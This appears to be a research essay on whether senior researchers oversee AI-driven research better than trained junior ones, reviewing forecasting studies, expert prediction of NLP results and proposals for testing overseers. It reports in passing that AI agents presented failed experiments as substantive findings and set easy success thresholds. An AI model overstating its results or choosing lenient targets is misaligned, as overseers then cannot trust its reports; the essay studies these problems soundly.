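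Testing people on past accuracy works only where the answers become known. Experiments and replications provide answers, often within a few years. It may take decades to learn whether a research question was worth asking, and a funding agency may never learn whether it was right to reject a proposal, because nobody did the work.

A reliable score also needs many answers. Wintle's team chose 25 findings because Brier scores are unstable when a person answers fewer than 20 questions. If a scientist reviews ten papers a year and other researchers repeat one in fifty of the studies, collecting 20 verdicts that can be scored would take 100 years. Organisers can speed this up by using findings that others have already tried to replicate, but the candidates must not know the outcomes.

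An organiser can average judgments even when nobody can score the judges, because individual errors still cancel. But without known answers, the organiser can't tell how large the judges' shared error is. Judges who agree closely may be right, or they may all have learned the same mistake.

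## What does this mean for relying on senior researchers to oversee AI research?

AI companies already depend on overseers, people who direct AI systems and judge the research they produce. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

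Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, released similar figures the same month. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. At any given time, about 30,000 AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. People were involved in every area that Anthropic measured.

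Some of the AI research that needs oversight is about safety. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and expects that it could also do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If an overseer wrongly accepts a study, other researchers may waste months on it, and if the study claims that a safety method works, the company may also release an unsafe system.

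### From the studies to the overseers

The evidence on scientists' judgment suggests a short argument against choosing overseers by seniority:

1. People will decide which questions AI systems investigate and which results to trust.
2. Organisations will give those decisions to their senior researchers.
3. Senior scientists judge research no better than trained junior ones.
4. Overseeing AI research requires the same judgment that the studies measured.
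5. Senior researchers will therefore oversee AI research no better than trained junior ones.

The claim that people will make the decisions matches current practice. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. It is unclear how long this will last. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says people have an advantage in research taste "for now", and suggests that AI systems might acquire this taste as they have acquired other skills.

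The claim about senior researchers is only partly true, since it applies better to choosing a research direction than to everyday checking. According to Anthropic, its staff get more open-ended tasks as they gain experience, and the most senior people decide which problems are worth working on. But everyone who uses agents has to check the agents' work, and by mid-August the median OpenAI researcher was using agents daily.

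The third claim has the most evidence, but it's easy to overstate. Higher-ranked reviewers did not write better reports at any of the five medical journals, and the button-pressing study almost ruled out that full professors forecast better than assistant professors. The replication studies were too small to detect a moderate advantage for senior researchers. The closest comparison in AI is the ICML experiment, where students who had passed a reviewing test got higher ratings than experienced reviewers, but the students also had mentors and lighter workloads.

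The fourth claim is the weakest because overseeing involves several tasks, and the studies cover some much better than others. It also depends on judging a machine's research being like judging a colleague's. The judges in the studies were mostly assessing their peers, but an overseer may have to assess work on a problem that the AI system understands better than anyone at the organization.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that senior researchers are no better than junior ones at overseeing AI research. Both groups could be good at it, or both could be bad.

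### Four tasks

| Task | Closest evidence | Did seniority help? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing problems | Very little, because nobody can easily score the choices | Unknown |
| Predicting whether an approach will work | Forecasts of experiments and replications | No clear advantage |
| Judging finished work | Editors' ratings of reviewers' reports | No, and younger reviewers did slightly better |
| Noticing a hidden flaw | Tests with planted errors | Main results not separated by rank |

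Companies most want senior people to choose problems, but the evidence is thinnest for this skill. One way to measure it is to test whether someone can anticipate what the field will do next. *IdeaTaste* (2026) applies this test to AI systems by comparing their proposals with papers that human researchers later released. But the benchmark measures agreement with other researchers, and a close match doesn't imply better research, according to its appendix. An organisation that tested overseers this way would favour people who think like their colleagues.

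Experience may still help researchers choose problems. Someone who watched a line of research fail fifteen years ago may know why it failed, even if the failure was never published. None of the studies tested that kind of knowledge, so they don't justify excluding senior researchers from that choice.

Overseers constantly make small predictions about whether an approach will work, which is the task that forecasting studies measure. Anthropic examined 129 moments when its own researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, had taken a detour. It showed several Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better step. It preferred the step chosen by the best model in April 2026 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments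 where the researcher's choice could be improved, so the result doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall. It does show that capable researchers lose time on bad next steps, but not whether senior researchers do so less often.

An overseer can be good at judging finished work and poor at finding hidden flaws in it. A person may correctly see that a study is weak and uninteresting yet miss the coding error that produced its main result. Anthropic estimated that if Claude had reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company describes the engineers who wrote that code as among the best in the world, so the bugs got through despite their skill. The estimate doesn't include how many false alarms the automated reviews would have raised, and a second human reader might have caught some of the bugs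 too.

AI authorship may also make experience less useful for spotting flaws. Reviewers who have read many papers by people may have learned that careless writing goes with careless experiments. An AI system can write a fluent report on a broken experiment, so that cue stops working. The online workers who judged psychology papers already relied too much on clear writing.

### Experts in language processing

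The closest evidence on how well experts predict AI research results comes from natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in this field which of two research ideas had worked better. Each pair came from a published paper that had compared the two ideas on several benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and the better idea was the one that had won on more of them. The experts saw descriptions of both ideas without the results.

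The team assigned five experts to each of five topics, with 45 pairs in total. The experts, 68% of whom had published on their assigned topic, spent an average of nine minutes on each pair and wrote down a reason for each choice. The team took the majority choice of each group of five as its joint prediction.

The majority was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about the same as chance. The team's AI system was right on 29, or 64.4%. It combined a search for related papers with a version of the language model GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs. Leading models without that training did no better than chance, even with the same search.

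Wen and colleagues describe the system's lead over the experts as large, but it amounts to seven pairs out of 45. If the experts' mistakes were unrelated to the system's, a gap at least that big would arise by chance about one time in seven. The system's 77% accuracy on the full test set of 1,585 pairs is much stronger evidence that it has some skill. But no experts judged the full set, so that result doesn't show how far ahead of them the system is. With only 45 pairs judged, the true accuracy of such expert panels could be anywhere from about 35% to 63%.

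The experts didn't agree with one another much either. On average, an expert's answer matched the majority of the panel 75.1% of the time. That sounds high, but each expert's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people flipping coins would split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 with probabilities of 1/16, 5/16 and 10/16, so the average share voting with the majority would be

(5 × 1/16 + 4 × 5/16 + 3 × 10/16) / 5 = 69%.

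The experts' predictions were therefore only a little more consistent than coin flips. In the button-pressing study, by contrast, academics tended to make the same mistakes. Pooling judgments can remove individual errors if the judges have some skill, but it doesn't help if they have none. If each of five independent judges is right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time, but if each is right 50% of the time, the majority is also right 50% of the time.

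Wen and colleagues also calculated a "ceiling" for human performance by taking the best expert on each topic, which gave 60.0% accuracy. They chose and scored the best experts on the same pairs, so luck inflates this figure. Each expert judged about nine pairs. If five people guess at random on nine pairs each, the luckiest will get about 69% right on average, so a score of 60% is not evidence that the panels included a skilled forecaster.

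The study doesn't show whether experience mattered. The experts had published between 2 and 90 papers and had h-indices from 2 to 41, but the paper doesn't break down accuracy by either measure. Its abstract describes this kind of prediction as a skill that experts can acquire only "through substantial experience", but the experiment did not test that claim. The most experienced panel members could have been much better than chance but outvoted by less experienced ones, and the published figures would not show it.

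The task was also harder in some ways than an overseer's. An overseer can read the code, ask why the AI system expects an idea to work, and run a small version of the experiment first. But choosing which small experiments to run requires some of the same foresight. When the more mathematical of two ideas was the weaker one, the mathematics often misled the experts, which is also worrying for people who judge AI proposals.

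Two later studies tested only AI systems, but their results help show how well research outcomes can be predicted. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained a small model that chose the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for the much larger GPT-5. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked five models to predict how much each of 269 changes to a machine-learning program would alter its score. The best model correctly predicted the direction of the score change 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of the score changes. The study didn't test people on the same task.

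These results do show that machine learning outcomes are partly predictable from a description of the idea, so the field has the reliable cues people need to learn from practice. Researchers might be able to become good at this kind of prediction, even though the experts in the 2025 study were not.

### Authors who judged AI papers

Finished AI research is easier to assess than a proposal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to computing power to produce a paper good enough for a leading conference. The team behind each original paper, who were best placed to judge the agent's version, then graded it as if reviewing it for the conference.

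The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall, with confidence of 4 and 5 out of 5. The agents did all the engineering without help, but they chose unprincipled data and experiments, and their conclusions did not follow from the evidence. They tested promising ideas on small, hand-made or synthetic data sets, then presented the failures as substantive findings. A repeat of one project with a different model had a similar outcome.

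This arrangement is close to what AI companies plan, because a researcher hands over a question and decides whether the answer is good. But the judges had spent months on the same question, and the team reports that such grading takes an expert days. Few reviewers have that much background or time. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

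The study can't show that those advantages were necessary. The authors knew that an AI system had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were also poor, like those in the *BMJ* training trial, so a judge who disliked all AI research would have reached the same verdict as a careful one.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which had not spent months on the problem. Over dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they pointed out many of the faults that the authors later found. Rejecting these two papers may therefore not have required deep knowledge of the topic. Such knowledge would matter more for a paper that is nearly right, but the experiment didn't produce one.

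In the *IdeaTaste* study, experts who didn't know who had written what rated AI proposals as less feasible and less likely to succeed than papers by people. The comparison covered only proposals and papers that didn't match the other group's work, and nobody tested whether the AI ideas would have failed. Earlier work summarised by Kanke suggests caution. Expert researchers comparing ideas blind rated a language model's ideas as more novel than people's, but the model's advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

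### Is judging research easier than doing it?

People who work on AI safety have argued for years about whether humans can supervise research they couldn't have done themselves. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluating work is generally easier than generating it. If he is right, AI systems could take over much of alignment research while people check the results. The time each task takes supports him. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, researchers needed days to grade a paper on a question that had taken them months to answer, and a journal reviewer usually needs only hours.

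But judging research can be easier than doing it and still be too hard to do reliably. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial found about three of nine major errors in papers that had taken far longer to produce than to review. How reliable an overseer needs to be depends on how much of the AI's work is sound. Suppose AI agents produce 100 papers, of which 20 are sound, and an overseer catches 70% of the flawed papers and wrongly rejects 20% of the sound ones. She then accepts 24 flawed papers and 16 sound ones, so 60% of the papers she accepts are flawed, even though she judged 72 of the 100 correctly.

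A second overseer would help if he made different mistakes from the first. If the company accepts only papers that both approve, about 7 flawed papers and 13 sound ones get through, which lowers the share of flawed papers to 36%. He would not help if he was trained the same way and overlooked exactly what she overlooks.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees with the plan to delegate. He argues that a buyer who lacks expertise in alignment can't tell good alignment work from bad, whether a person or a machine produced it, so paying for more of it doesn't help. The study of AI papers fits his view as well as Leike's. Its authors were able to grade the papers in days partly because they had already spent months on the question.

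Wentworth's argument is more troubling if seniority is a poor sign of good judgment, because a company that can't judge the research may also be unable to tell which advisers can, and would normally rely on their titles and citations. The company could instead test advisers on questions with known answers, since a manager can count how many of an adviser's predictions came true without understanding them. The SCORE results also suggest that groups made up mostly of trained people can recognise weak findings outside their own specialty.

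That workaround applies only to research whose results can be checked. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which people can check against experiments, from conceptual research, which relies much more on argument and is harder to evaluate. One conceptual example is an argument that a safety method that works on today's systems will still work on much more capable ones. Nobody can run the decisive experiment until those systems exist, and by then it may be too late for the answer to help.

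Anthropic's own experiment in automated alignment research was at the empirical end. Human researchers and Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of a performance gap the supervision closed, where 0% meant the stronger model did only as well as its weak supervisor and 100% meant it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, and Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. People at any level of seniority could compare these scores.

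But human researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The hard question had shifted from whether the agents did well to whether the score measured anything that mattered. Answering that is closer to conceptual research, and overseers will rarely find out quickly whether they got it right.

Leike's and Wentworth's claims can both be true of different kinds of work. When an experiment or a formal proof can settle a question, evaluating the work takes little effort and doesn't require a senior researcher. Organisations most want an expert's opinion on the remaining questions, but those are also where they have the least evidence about whose opinion to trust.

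### Would overseers do better than reviewers?

If ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* fell because unpaid reviewers lost interest, the decline is weak evidence about a senior researcher who is paid to concentrate on overseeing AI research. This objection applies more to the evidence from journals than to the forecasting studies. Professors who spent longer on the button-pressing survey did no better. Wen and colleagues paid their experts $50 for about 80 minutes' work, and the experts' answers were still no better than chance, though a fixed payment rewards finishing more than being right.

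Overseers also may not have time to be attentive. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. If its researchers did nothing but check that work, they would have about 2.6 hours for each eight hours of it, and they also have to write, plan and attend meetings. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. A paid overseer with many results to check and little time may be less careful than an unpaid reviewer with one manuscript.

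There is more reason to expect improvement from overseers than from reviewers, because overseers would get much faster feedback. A machine-learning experiment can finish in hours, so someone who directs ten a week sees about 500 results a year. With experience, an overseer might therefore become much better at predicting results.

Feedback isn't this fast for all four tasks, though. The overseer learns quickly whether a change improved a score, but may wait years to learn whether the problem was worth solving. And if an AI system's evaluation code contains an error that makes every method look good, she will conclude from her daily feedback that her favourite methods work.

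Another objection is that overseers need knowledge that takes years to acquire. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool, provides some support for this. People made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This measures how well people can direct an AI system, but not whether they noticed when the result was wrong.

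Knowing a subject is also different from being senior. A doctoral student who works on a problem every day may know more about it than the head of the laboratory, particularly in a field where important methods are only two or three years old. The reviewer who improved manuscripts at *Medicina Clínica* was a statistician, chosen for knowledge of methods. The sensible response to the objection is to check directly that overseers know the methods and the topic.

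The studies of seniority mostly compare professors with junior academics and doctoral students, so they don't show that anyone could oversee research. On some measures, trained people did better than untrained ones. The evidence is far from enough to justify replacing professors with untrained staff.

### Choosing and testing overseers

An organisation could start by treating the four tasks as separate jobs. It might ask senior researchers to propose problems, since nobody has shown that they are worse at it and they may know about past failures. It could let whoever does best on a test check the experiments, even if that person is junior. Organisations usually give all the decisions to the most senior person, but nothing in the evidence supports the assumption that someone good at one task is good at the others.

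AI companies are unusually well placed to test people's predictions because they run many experiments whose results aren't public, so a candidate can't have read the answer. A company could show candidates pairs of ideas it has already tested and ask which one worked better.

Such a test would need about 194 pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is guessing. At nine minutes a pair, that is about 29 hours of work, which is a lot to ask of a job applicant. Existing staff could do it without setting aside any time, by recording a prediction before each experiment they commission. At four experiments a week, they would reach 194 predictions in about a year.

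In Kanke's study of AI agents, the agents stated in advance what result would count as success, and the threshold they chose often determined whether they succeeded. In one case, four groups of agents ran similar experiments, and three AI reviewers read all four results as support for the same idea. Three groups had required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had required 8 and failed. Overseers who record their predictions should therefore predict the size of the effect as well as whether the experiment will meet its threshold, because otherwise they could build an excellent record by setting easy targets.

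An organisation could also test the choice of experiments more directly by giving senior and junior staff the same tasks from *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark of research taste in AI systems, and comparing the two groups. For the benchmark, 24 experts attempted the tasks, and the best attempt at each became the human standard. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. Everyone working on a task had the same computing budget and time limit, and the same AI model wrote the code, but the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. Differences in scores should therefore mostly reflect which experiments people chose and how they interpreted the results, which is close to an overseer's work.

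To test how well people spot hidden flaws, a company could plant errors in some AI-written research reports and mix them with sound ones. The errors should be ones that agents really make, such as testing an idea on a tiny hand-made data set or drawing a firm conclusion from too little data. The score should count sound reports wrongly flagged as well as flaws found. With 20 flawed reports and 20 sound ones, someone who flags all 40 catches every flaw but can't tell the two kinds apart. Someone who flags 14 of the flawed reports and 3 of the sound ones is a much better judge, but would rank lower if only the flaws found were counted. After the test, the company could show people which errors they missed.

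Whoever passes, the company should still collect several independent opinions on important decisions. According to Bansal and colleagues, under simple assumptions, if a person's predictions have a correlation of *r* with the results, their top-ranked idea will on average deliver a fraction *r* of the advantage that the best idea has over an average one. In the button-pressing study, averaging five academics' forecasts raised the rank-order correlation from 0.42 to 0.65. If the rule roughly holds for those figures, asking five people instead of one would raise the expected gain by about half, far more than the company could get by requiring the forecaster to be a professor.

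AI reviewers could provide some of the extra opinions, but they need the same tests. Kanke cites research finding that language models are strongly biased towards approving a proposal when asked whether it is sound. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, AI reviewers never approved anything. A company that relied on either kind without checking would get nearly the same verdict on every proposal.

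None of these tests works for conceptual research, which has no known answers to score judgments against. A company could still ask several people, including some outsiders, to assess a conceptual argument separately and in writing before they discuss it. Each could name the assumption they doubt most and the evidence that would change their verdict. If they disagree about whether a safety argument is sound, the company shouldn't let the most senior person decide, and it shouldn't release a system whose safety depends on that argument.
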